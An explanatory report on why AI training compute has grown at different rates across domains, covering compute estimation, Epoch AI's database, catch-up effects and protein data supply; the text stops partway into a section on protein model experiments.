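# Why training compute growth differs across AI application domains

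## What is training compute, and what counts as a domain?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in an AI model's final training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers describe hardware speed in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second. Training compute totals are so large that researchers write them in scientific notation, where 1e23 means a 1 followed by 23 zeros.

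Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that the compute used to train notable models grew about four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Growth differed widely between fields of application, or domains. Training compute grew faster for language models than for other domains after 2020, while its growth slowed for protein models after 2021. Speech recognition, image recognition and game playing stopped showing growth trends of their own.

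The reasons training compute grows at different rates across domains matter to forecasters, who extrapolate these trends and could be badly misled if they applied a growth rate from language models to biology. They also matter for regulation, because at least one government has set compute thresholds that differ by domain.

### Estimating compute from parameters and data

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which have many adjustable values called parameters. During training, the computer repeatedly feeds data through the network, measures how wrong the predictions are and adjusts the parameters slightly. The data are divided into units called tokens. A token might be a word fragment for a language model, an amino acid for a protein model or a short slice of sound for a speech model.

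Developers often publish the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens (D) but not the compute. Fortunately the first two are usually enough. To make a prediction from one token, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, so this "forward pass" costs about 2N operations. Next comes the "backward pass", which works out how each parameter should change. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the backward pass needs two calculations in each layer of the network: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds another 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and so the training compute C is roughly:

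C = 6ND

xTrimoPGLM-100B, for example, is a protein language model, which learns from amino-acid sequences as a language model learns from text. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *xTrimoPGLM* that it has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 1e11 × 1e12 = 6e23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. D here counts all tokens processed, including repeats. The training set held only about 200 billion amino acids, so the model must have gone through it around five times on average.

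The formula is a rule of thumb that fits some domains better than others. It works well for transformers, the type of network behind most large language and protein models. Convolutional networks, for years the standard choice in image recognition, apply the same parameter at many positions in an image, so estimating their compute requires counting connections instead of parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so N includes only those.

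### Estimating compute from chips and hours

If a developer describes the hardware but says little about the model, training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed the chips actually achieve. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. It is typically 30–50% for large runs spread over many chips, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

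The protein model is a good test because the details needed for both methods are public. Chen and colleagues used 768 Nvidia A100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* dates the run from 18 January to 30 June 2023, or 163 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1e14 FLOP/s. At 30–50% utilisation, the total is 1.0e24 to 1.7e24 FLOP, which is 1.7 to 2.8 times the 6ND estimate. The two estimates would match if utilisation were about 18%. That is low, though GPT-3's run reached only about 25%, and some of the chips may also have sat idle for part of those months.

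The two methods often agree more closely than this. For Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, Epoch AI's *Records* gives 8.4e23 FLOP from parameters and tokens and 7.7e23 from chip-hours. For DNABERT, a much smaller model of DNA sequences, Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives 8.1e19 and 1.4e20, and the database records a value in between. Where both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers counting operations because this avoids guessing the utilisation.

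Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compared the two methods on several models and concluded that most estimates were right to within a factor of two. To see how much such errors could change the growth rates, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 and refitted the trends, repeating this a thousand times. Epoch AI now uses wider error ranges. It is 90% sure that an estimate marked "confident" is within a factor of 3, one marked "likely" within a factor of 10 and one marked "speculative" within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is marked speculative because it rests on secondhand reports.

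In a domain where compute grows 4x a year, a factor-of-two error in a compute estimate equals half a year's growth. An error of that size hardly affects a trend based on a hundred models over a decade, but it can matter a lot with ten models over three years, which is often all the smaller domains have. An error that affects a whole domain equally would move its trend line up or down without changing the slope. Errors that grow over time are more worrying because they change the slope. They are most likely in language models, whose leading developers now publish few training details. Epoch AI has had to infer the compute for some of these models from benchmark scores.

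### What the total includes

Developers usually train large models in stages. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, uses broad data, such as text from across the web or protein sequences from many organisms. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Epoch AI adds the compute from both stages, even if a different developer pretrained the base model.

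This can produce odd-looking entries such as Llama-molinst-protein-7b, a small Llama language model that researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions about proteins. It works on biological problems, but nearly all of its compute went into training on ordinary text.

The count also covers only the final training run. Developers often train a model several times to choose settings such as the number of layers, but their papers rarely report the compute used, so Sevilla and colleagues left those attempts out. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that most of that spending goes to other work. A domain could therefore use a lot of compute on experiments without showing any growth in these figures.

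Training compute covers different work in different domains. Systems that learn games by playing against themselves have to generate their own training data, and most of the compute recorded for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, was used to simulate games. Early language models learned from text written by people, and compute figures don't include the effort of writing it.

### How models get into the database

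Most of the evidence on growth by domain comes from Epoch AI's database, so its selection rules affect the results. Epoch AI lists 3,731 models, of which 1,429 have a compute estimate and 1,128 count as "notable". Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
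- more than a million monthly users
- the best result of its time on a recognised benchmark or, failing that, other convincing evidence that it led its field
- historical significance

Epoch AI's staff can also add models that they judge to be equally important.

The 2022 study and Epoch AI's 2024 analysis both used an earlier, lower citation threshold of 1,000, so growth rates published in different years cover slightly different sets of models. The cost criterion is a separate problem because it selects models by something very close to training compute, the quantity under study. Expensive models are included automatically, while cheap ones need citations, users or a record. New models have had little time to collect citations, so I expect the recent entries to include a disproportionate share of expensive ones.

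Many analyses cover only frontier models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines these as models that were among the ten with the most training compute when they were released, though elsewhere the same documentation uses a cut-off of five. The choice seems to matter little, since the growth rate stayed fairly stable when Epoch AI tried every cut-off from 1 to 20 in its 2024 analysis.

### What counts as a domain

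A domain is the kind of task or data that developers build a model for, such as language, vision, speech, games or biology. Epoch AI's database uses broad domain labels, and one model can have several. A separate label records the specific task, such as question answering or weather forecasting.

Multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data such as text, images and sound, are the hardest to assign to a domain. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI grouped GPT-4 and similar multimodal systems with the language models. If they also count as vision models, the largest vision models used as much training compute as the largest language models; otherwise, the largest vision models used far less. Some of the apparent divergence between domains therefore depends on this choice.

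Small domains may also have too few models to fit a trend. Sevilla and colleagues had 36 language models, 25 vision models and 13 game-playing systems. They grouped the remaining 19 systems, including speech, robotics, driving and recommender systems, as "other", so their study has no separate growth rate for speech. The database has since grown, but unevenly. In June 2026 it held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models developed since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that coverage is probably worse in specialised domains such as audio generation. If the database shows no large audio model in some year, that is only weak evidence that nobody trained one.

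Domain labels have had legal consequences too. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, made developers report to the government on any model trained with more than 1e26 operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 1e23, a thousand times lower. xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained with 6e23 FLOP, six times the biological threshold.

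Epoch AI pointed out that the word "primarily" left a gap. All known protein sequences totaled roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, while a general model trained with 1e25 FLOP would typically use around 10 trillion. A developer could have added every known protein sequence to such a model's training data and stayed below the threshold that applied to it, because most of the data would still have been text.

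### Scaling laws

Developers keep buying more compute because a model's error tends to fall in a regular way as compute rises. A scaling law is a fitted formula that describes this. One common form is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts data, and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the error that remains however much compute the developer adds, because no model can predict the next word or amino acid perfectly. A sets the size of the reducible error. The scaling exponent, a, determines how fast the reducible error falls as compute grows. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies that error by 10^(-a), so a larger exponent means a bigger improvement from the same increase in compute. Chen and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to their protein models but left out E.

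A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of data, because training compute (C) depends on the number of parameters (N) times the amount of data (D). Compute-optimal training means choosing the split that gives the lowest error. A developer who runs out of data can't always choose that split, and may get less from extra compute than the scaling law predicts.

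### Six candidate explanations

Several of these could be true at once, and they may carry different weight in different domains:

- **Catching up:** a domain that starts with small training runs can grow very quickly until it reaches the largest runs that anyone can afford, and then has to slow down.
- **Data supply:** developers have less reason to add compute in a domain where they are short of new, useful training data.
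- **Scaling exponents:** error may fall faster with added compute in some domains than in others, which would make large runs there a better investment.
- **Commercial returns:** companies may put their compute where they expect customers to pay for better models.
- **Ease of checking:** where software can check an answer automatically, as with computer programs and formal proofs, developers can use the result as a training signal and spend more compute without paying people to grade answers.
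- **Transfer from general models:** what a large pretrained model learned from other data may carry over to a domain so well that nobody needs a separate large run for it.

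## How much has growth differed between domains, and how much of that is catching up?

As late as 2022, training compute seemed to be growing at similar rates in language and vision. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to each domain for 2009 to 2022 and reported each domain's doubling time in months. Compute that doubles every T months multiplies by 2^(12/T) each year, which gives the yearly growth rates in the last column.

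| Domain | Models | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Yearly growth (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 (5.1 to 7.4) | 4.0x (3.1x to 5.1x) |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 (4.1 to 6.2) | 5.7x (3.8x to 7.6x) |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 (−4.1 to 35.5) | 6.3x (about 1x to 13x) |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 (5.8 to 8.2) | 3.4x (2.8x to 4.2x) |

Training compute grew slightly faster for language models than for vision models, but the uncertainty intervals for the two growth rates overlap, and the paper concluded that both domains followed the same pattern as the full dataset. They differed more clearly in how much compute they used. By the end of the period, language models had reached about 2e23 FLOP, some 30 times more than vision models, at about 6e21.

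The games estimate is the highest of the four, but it is close to meaningless because its interval runs from no growth to about 13x a year. The negative doubling time means that compute shrank in some of the random resamples used to calculate the interval. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that they had too few systems, that each game might be its own domain, or that nobody had scaled up systems for games as steadily as in other domains.

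### Language models pull ahead

In 2024, Epoch AI had more than three times as many compute estimates and found a much faster trend for language. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year (90% interval 7.4x to 12.2x) between June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, and May 2024. Compute for notable models in all domains grew 4.1x a year (3.7x to 4.6x) from 2010 to May 2024.

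Part of that 9.5x probably comes from a change in which language models count as notable. Epoch AI's table of notable models has 26 language models from June 2017 to the end of 2018, and 15 of them used less than 1e18 FLOP. Many were small networks that set records on text-prediction benchmarks. Such models later stopped appearing in the table, and every language model listed from 2024 or 2025 used more than 1e21 FLOP. A trend line fitted to all the language models therefore rises faster than the training compute of the largest ones did.

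The ten largest language models at each date avoid most of this problem. A single straight trend puts their growth at 10x a year, but a line with a bend fitted better in 98% of Epoch AI's resamples. The bend came in June 2020 (90% interval April 2019 to December 2021), within weeks of GPT-3's release, and growth after it was 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x). Epoch AI calls this growth range a 90% interval in its text and an 80% interval in its summary table. A line with both a bend and a sudden jump fits about equally well and gives 6.7x a year (3.5x to 9.3x) after 2020, so the new rate is quite uncertain.

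The largest individual runs suggest a rate near the lower end. GPT-3 used 3.1e23 FLOP in May 2020, and xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 5.0e26 FLOP in July 2025, an increase of 4.2x a year.

Growth in training compute for the largest language models slowed in 2020, but their lead over the largest models in other domains widened greatly afterwards. GPT-3 used only about three times as much compute as the largest game-playing model at the time, DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, and 12 times as much as the largest image-recognition model, Google's Noisy Student.

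The other domains then slowed more than language did. Among the dedicated image-recognition models in the table, the record for training compute grew only 1.8x a year, from 2.6e22 FLOP for Noisy Student in November 2019 to 1.9e23 for Google's ViT-22B in February 2023. That record stood until at least September 2025, as general multimodal models took over much of the work. Epoch AI put growth across vision models at around 4x a year in early 2024, but that average is a poor guide to the largest vision runs.

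### Two growth rates for biology

In January 2024 Epoch AI reported that compute for biological sequence models, which learn from protein, DNA or RNA sequences, had grown 8–10x a year over the previous six years. That would put biology level with language. A later analysis by Epoch AI split the field into two groups and found much slower recent growth in both:

- **Protein language models** grew 3.7x a year (2.0x to 6.0x) after a break in May 2021 (December 2020 to October 2022).
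- **Specialised protein models**, which predict a particular property such as a protein's structure, grew 2.2x a year (1.1x to 7.4x) after a break in May 2022 (January 2020 to November 2022). DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known example.

The two analyses differ mostly because they measured different things. The earlier one fitted a single exponential trend to models from 2018 to 2023 and didn't test for a break, so it averaged fast years with slow ones. Epoch AI also dropped the smallest 20%, 30% or 40% of models in each one-year window from that analysis, because the full set fitted a single trend poorly. The three cut-offs gave growth rates from 8.7x to 10.4x, so the published range of 8–10x shows how much the estimate varies with the cut-off and isn't a confidence interval. The later analysis kept only the four largest models of each type at any date.

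Both results could be true. If compute grew 9x a year on average over the six years but only 3.7x a year from May 2021, it must have grown about 18x a year before that. Training compute for the largest biology models in Epoch AI's table did grow about that fast. DeepLoc, which predicts where in a cell a protein ends up, used 5.8e17 FLOP in July 2017, and the protein language model ProtBERT-BFD used 3.9e22 FLOP in May 2021, a rise of 18x a year. This check is rough because it compares only two models, and they are of different types.

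When they announced Epoch AI's expanded biology dataset in 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov also described rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 followed by a relative slowdown. A forecaster who extended the 2024 figure would have greatly overestimated growth, because 9x a year compounds to about 730x in three years, while 3.7x a year compounds to about 51x.

### How catching up works

Catching up can be fast because the necessary chips already exist. A lab that has been using eight chips can move to 800 without waiting for faster hardware or a new data centre, and it may still spend far less than the biggest developers. Once its training runs are as large as anyone can afford, further growth depends on how quickly chips improve and clusters and budgets grow, which limits every domain.

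The time a domain needs to catch up depends on how far behind it is and how much faster it grows than the frontier:

years to catch up = log(gap) / log(domain growth ÷ frontier growth)

If a domain starts with one-thousandth of the frontier's training compute and grows 10x a year while the frontier grows 4x, it takes about seven and a half years to catch up. Its growth looks extraordinary during that time, but a forecaster shouldn't expect it to last.

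Epoch AI suggested that training compute for language models started low, caught up with the frontier as the field became popular, and then grew more slowly. It gave a similar explanation for why growth among frontier models of all kinds slowed around 2018, to 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x). Before then, it suggested, experiments were small compared with the computing power available, but training runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI said it was not confident in this explanation.

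Growth rates at the leading companies give some support to the idea of a shared limit. The training compute of the largest models grew 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta. However, these estimates cover different periods and have wide uncertainty intervals.

If catching up fully explained the differences in growth between domains, each domain's training compute would grow more slowly once its largest runs matched the largest in any domain, and would then grow at the same rate as the frontier.

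### Does language fit?

The timing fits the catching-up explanation well. Training compute growth among the ten largest language models slowed around June 2020, just as GPT-3 became the largest model of any kind. Their later growth of 5.0x a year is also close to the frontier's 4.2x.

That second match is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models came to make up the frontier. By the compute estimates in Epoch AI's table, they were four of the ten largest models of any kind in early June 2017, six when GPT-3 appeared, and all ten by the end of 2022. From then on, the two growth rates are calculated from almost the same models, so they could hardly differ.

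Language as a whole did not start from a low base either. In June 2017 the largest model of any kind was already a language model, Google's translation system GNMT, which had used 6.6e21 FLOP in 2016. GPT-3 used 47 times as much, but it came 3.7 years later, so the language record grew only about 2.9x a year over that period. The fast growth came from models behind the record-holder. Catching up still explains growth in language well if it means that many developers caught up with what a few teams, mostly at Google, were already doing.

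### Do the other domains fit?

Protein language models were close to catching up with the frontier when their growth slowed in May 2021. ProtBERT-BFD had by then used about an eighth as much compute as GPT-3. If protein models had kept growing 18x a year, they would have caught up in about a year and a half. Instead, the gap widened. In June 2024, ESM3, from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, used 1.1e24 FLOP, but Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already used 45 times as much.

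Compute growth for specialised protein models slowed when they were much further from the frontier. In May 2022, the largest structure predictor, AlphaFold-Multimer, had used 4.4e21 FLOP, and Google's language model PaLM had used about 570 times as much.

Many protein models come from universities and small companies, which can afford much less compute than Google. Some of these developers may have reached a lower limit of their own, after which their compute would grow at roughly the frontier's pace, and 3.7x a year is close to 4.2x. This can't be true of DeepMind, which used far more compute for its language models. AlphaFold-Multimer came out in October 2021, and two months later DeepMind presented Gopher, a language model that had used more than 140 times as much compute. By the time AlphaFold 3 appeared in May 2024, with 4.1e22 FLOP, the merged Google DeepMind had already trained Gemini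 1.0 Ultra with about 1,200 times as much.

Meta followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its protein model ESM2-15B, from July 2022, used 7.4e22 FLOP, while its language model OPT-175B, from two months earlier, used nearly six times as much. These companies had the chips and money to train larger protein models but used them for other work, so something else held protein models back. One possibility is a shortage of useful new data.

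Catching up explains games even less well, because game-playing models had already reached the frontier. AlphaStar used 1.1e23 FLOP in October 2019, more than any earlier model in Epoch AI's table. Rough estimates that Sevilla and colleagues collected put its cost at $12 million, against about $4.6 million for GPT-3. If catching up were the whole explanation, compute for game-playing models would have kept growing with the frontier, but it fell. DeepMind's Student of Games used a third as much compute as AlphaStar in December 2021, and its DreamerV3 used 500 times less in January 2023.

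Catching up probably accounts for much of the gap in growth rates between language and vision. Language's growth rate fell from 9.5x to 5.0x once it reached the frontier, while vision's stayed at about 4x. Catching up explains very little of the gap in compute between the largest models, because nearly all of that gap opened after language had caught up. The largest language model had used 12 times as much compute as the largest dedicated image-recognition model in May 2020, and about 2,600 times as much by September 2025.

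### How reliable are these growth rates?

The biology estimates rest on very few models. Epoch AI's dataset had 361 biology models, of which 163 had compute estimates. Keeping only the four largest of each type at any date left 18 protein language models and 17 specialised ones, with fewer still after each break. The results depend on how many models are kept:

| Largest models kept at each date | Protein language models: break and later growth | Specialised protein models: break and later growth |
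|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2021, 4.0x (2.0x to 7.5x) | December 2020, 2.3x (1.3x to 4.4x) |
| 4 | May 2021, 3.7x (2.0x to 6.0x) | May 2022, 2.2x (1.1x to 7.4x) |
| 10 | September 2021, 2.7x (0.7x to 8.3x) | December 2022, 4.3x (0.3x to 22x) |

With a cut-off of ten, training compute appears to grow faster for specialised models than for protein language models, the reverse of the other two rows, but both intervals include declining compute. Epoch AI chose a cut-off of four as a compromise, because a cut-off of one left only 11 models in each group and a cut-off of ten included models far from the frontier. The choice matters much less for frontier models of all kinds, as Section 1 noted.

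The breaks are uncertain too. Epoch AI tested whether each break was justified using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra complexity, so lower is better. For the ten largest language models, adding a break lowered the score by 15, and the score improved across the whole 90% interval. For protein language models, it lowered the score by only 2, and the interval ran from 37 points better to 4 points worse, so a single unbroken trend is still possible. But a slowdown seems likely, since all six central estimates in the table are well below 8x a year.

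With so few models, a single estimate can change a trend. The two estimates for xTrimoPGLM-100B in Section 1 differ noticeably, and it is one of only a handful of large protein models from after 2021. Small samples of language models have the same problem. Training compute for OpenAI's main GPT models appears to have grown 10.9x a year, but that trend is based on five models and has an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x.

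The data are also missing different models in different domains. In biology, models are missing mainly because Epoch AI reviewed the literature systematically only from 2020 onwards and included earlier models only if they were already well known. Epoch AI argues that a very large early model would have attracted attention, so missing data probably didn't create the slowdown. That seems reasonable, though missing models could still change the estimated growth rates.

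The main problem in language is secrecy, because Epoch AI's table leaves out models without a compute estimate. Its last entry is from September 2025, but it doesn't include OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out before then. The recent trend for the largest language models therefore depends heavily on which companies disclose enough to support an estimate.

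### Why AlphaGo Zero's estimate fell 300-fold

Changing what counts as training compute can matter more than any of this. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues cited a finding that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. That implies a total of about 2e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI now lists 6.5e20, roughly 300 times less.

The revision isn't in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, but the original paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), contains enough detail to work out a likely reason. In training, AlphaGo Zero played games against itself to create data, and its neural network then learned from positions in those games. One forward pass through the network takes about 3.4e10 FLOP, so the compute for each of these two parts can be estimated separately.

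**Learning:** the network trained on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or 6.3 billion positions. Each position needs a forward pass and a backward pass that costs twice as much:

6.3e9 × 3 × 3.4e10 ≈ 6.5e20 FLOP

**Self-play:** the program played 29 million games. At 1,600 simulated continuations per move, each with one forward pass, and an assumed 200 moves per game, the total is:

2.9e7 × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4e10 ≈ 3e23 FLOP

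The learning estimate matches the current entry exactly, and the self-play estimate is close to the old one, so Epoch AI almost certainly stopped counting self-play for this model. Epoch AI also says in its documentation that it calculates unreported training compute from chip-hours or from "backpropagation gradient updates", which happen only in the learning step. Section 1's statement that most of AlphaGo Zero's recorded compute was used to simulate games comes from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis and fits only the old figure.

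The revision also changes estimates of compute growth across AI as a whole. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported a 300,000-fold rise in compute between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. With Epoch AI's current estimates, the rise is about 1,400-fold.

Three years later, the LessWrong post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (alexlyzhov, 2021) argued that growth had almost stopped, because the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Most of this apparent stall came from using the old AlphaGo Zero figure, which counted self-play. In the current table, the largest run was GNMT at the start of 2018 and GPT-3 in early 2021, a difference of five and a half doublings.

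Either way of counting is reasonable, but mixing them makes entries hard to compare. The old figure includes the self-play, so it better reflects how much computing power DeepMind was willing to use on Go. The new figure leaves out the work of producing the data, which is closer to how most language models are counted. AlphaStar also learned largely by playing, yet its entry is still 1.1e23 FLOP. That is within a factor of two of the 6e22 that a commenter on alexlyzhov's post estimated from chip time, so the entry may count work that AlphaGo Zero's leaves out. If so, the games domain has no consistent series to fit a trend to, however many models Epoch AI adds.

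### Growth and scale by domain

The table below shows the growth rates alongside each domain's largest model in Epoch AI's table, which ends in September 2025. Only the language rows include general multimodal models, because otherwise Grok 4 would also count as the largest vision and speech model. OpenVLA's total includes the compute used to train the language model it was built on. If the frontier has kept growing 4–5x a year, the largest language run would now be roughly 4e27 to 5e27 FLOP, and the gaps in the last column would be wider.

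| Domain | Yearly growth | Period | Largest model listed | FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, all notable models | 9.5x (7.4x to 12.2x) | June 2017 to May 2024 | Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0e26 | – |
| Language, ten largest | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0e26 | – |
| Image recognition | 4.0x (3.1x to 5.1x) for all vision | 2009 to 2022 | ViT-22B (2023) | 1.9e23 | 2,600 times as much |
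| Image and video generation | No separate estimate | – | Movie Gen Video (2024) | 1.6e24 | 310 times as much |
| Protein language models | 3.7x (2.0x to 6.0x) | After May 2021 | ESM3 (2024) | 1.1e24 | 450 times as much |
| Specialised protein models | 2.2x (1.1x to 7.4x) | After May 2022 | AlphaFold 3 (2024) | 4.1e22 | 12,000 times as much |
| Games | No reliable trend | 2009 to 2022 | AlphaStar (2019) | 1.1e23 | 4,500 times as much |
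| Speech recognition | No separate estimate | – | ContextNet + Noisy Student (2020) | 8.2e21 | 61,000 times as much |
| Weather and earth science | No separate estimate | – | Pangu-Weather (2023) | 4.0e22 | 12,500 times as much |
| Robotics | No separate estimate | – | OpenVLA (2024) | 1.1e23 | 4,500 times as much |

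## Does the supply of training data set the pace?

A shortage of new sequences may explain why growth in training compute for protein models slowed while their largest developers still had spare chips. Data shortages would slow growth in some domains but not others, so they could also explain why growth rates differ across domains more generally.

### How data can limit compute

A larger model needs more data to make good use of its parameters. In 2022 a DeepMind team found, in the experiments behind its Chinchilla language model, that the best model size rises in proportion to the training data, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. A model that learns from D tokens should then have D/20 parameters, and the compute formula from Section 1 becomes:

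C = 6ND = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3·D²

Compute therefore rises with the square of the data. Twice as much data supports four times as much compute, because the model has twice as many parameters and each of them processes twice as many tokens. If a domain's data grow 20% a year, compute can grow 1.44x a year, and if they grow 6.5%, compute can grow only 1.13x. By the same formula, the largest language models, whose compute grew 5.0x a year, would have needed about 2.2 times as much data each year, and protein language models, at 3.7x, about 1.9 times as much.

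The supply of data limits growth only once developers are using all the data they can get. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion in 2024, according to Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*. Training data grew about 2.7x a year between the two models, far faster than people were writing new text, because developers were using more of what was already on the web. A domain with a large stock of unused data can grow like this for years and then slow suddenly to the rate at which new data appear. Catch-up growth produces the same kind of curve, so the curve's shape can't distinguish between the two explanations.

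The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from text and may be badly wrong elsewhere, with AlphaFold an extreme case. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures, held 213,000 entries when Epoch AI counted them for its 2024 analysis. At a few hundred amino acids each, that is very roughly 1e8 tokens, which by the formula would support 3e15 FLOP. AlphaFold 3 used 4.1e22, more than ten million times as much. Predicting a structure takes far more arithmetic per amino acid than predicting a sequence, because the network works on every pair of positions. DeepMind also went through the data many times and added structures predicted by earlier models. The formula cannot give the ceiling for a model like this, though it may still be a rough guide to how fast the ceiling rises.

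### What repeating data buys

Developers can also use the same data more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what this costs. They trained a language model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens four times over. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They also fitted a formula in which each further pass through the data is worth less than the one before:

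effective data = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(E−1)/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, E is the number of passes over them, and R*, estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeated data loses its value. With that estimate, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique data and 16 passes about 10.5 times, and the value never exceeds about 16 times, however many passes are made. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the 2023 finding this way: repeated data loses almost no value up to about four passes, still brings useful gains up to about 16, and brings none after 40.

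If training on the same data four times is nearly as good as having four times the data, compute can rise 16-fold without new data, because it scales with the square of the data. In a domain where compute grows 4x a year, that allows two years of growth. This works only once, and afterwards compute can again grow only with the square of the amount of unique data.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about the Chinchilla amount of data. The best number of passes falls as models get larger or see more tokens per parameter, so repetition probably helps least in the largest runs.

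*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradual loss of value with a penalty for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and gets worse on anything new. In this version, extra passes over the data eventually do harm, and a developer with compute left over should train a larger model instead. Much stronger weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, shrank the penalty by about 70%.

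The training method also affects how much a model can learn from limited data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a text, gain more from repeated data than models that predict the next token.

Developers can keep adding compute after they run out of new data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies the case where a developer has a fixed stock of tokens and unlimited compute, and can choose the number of passes over the data, the model size and the safeguards against overfitting. Adjusting each of these can lower the loss further, but by less than new data would have for the same money.

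### How much protein data is there?

Biology appears to have plenty of training data. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI counted roughly 7 billion protein sequences in the main public databases after removing the overlaps it could identify, about ten times more than the leading models of the time had used. Most of these sequences come from metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents and infer the proteins from the genes they find.

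The databases were growing at very different rates. The last column applies the square relation to each.

| Data | Database | Entries | Growth, 2022–23 | Compute growth supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | GenBank and its partner archives | 3.4 billion | 31% (GenBank only) | 1.72x |
| Metagenomic proteins | MGnify | 3 billion | 20% | 1.44x |
| Proteins with annotations | UniProtKB | 252 million | 6.7% | 1.14x |
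| Structures from experiments | Protein Data Bank | 213,000 | 6.5% | 1.13x |

Even DNA data, the fastest-growing type, could support less than half the rate at which training compute for protein language models has grown since 2021. The Protein Data Bank's growth doesn't seem to have sped up. Cai and colleagues report more than 250,000 structures in late 2026, which works out to growth of about 6% a year since Epoch AI's count.

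Raw counts also overstate how much a model can learn, because many sequences are near-copies of one another. Evolution makes small changes to the same protein across thousands of related species, and biologists have sequenced some branches of life far more thoroughly than others. To reduce this redundancy, curators of the UniRef database cluster sequences at 100%, 90% and 50% similarity, in versions called UniRef100, UniRef90 and UniRef50. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, show that UniRef100 has grown fastest and UniRef50 slowest, so a rising share of new entries closely resembles old ones.

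Removing near-copies from the training data can even improve a model. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), Meta's researchers found that a protein model with about 670 million parameters predicted sequences better after training on 45 million sequences from UniRef50 than after training on the much larger UniRef100.

Labels, which describe a protein's function or structure, are also scarce. Metagenomic databases rarely include them, and many of their sequences are missing one end. Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProtKB that experts annotate by hand, grew only 0.39% between 2022 and 2023. AI predictions can fill some of the gap. DeepMind's AlphaFold database held 214 million predicted structures at Epoch AI's count and Meta's ESM Atlas held 772 million, thousands of times more than the Protein Data Bank. But a model trained on predictions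 can learn their errors, and Epoch AI expected growth in this source to slow as the most useful predictions ran out.

### What happens when protein models get more data?

In the most useful experiments on this question, Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of protein language model. Causal models predict the next amino acid from the ones before it, as GPT-3 does with text. Masked models predict randomly hidden amino acids from the sequence on both sides.

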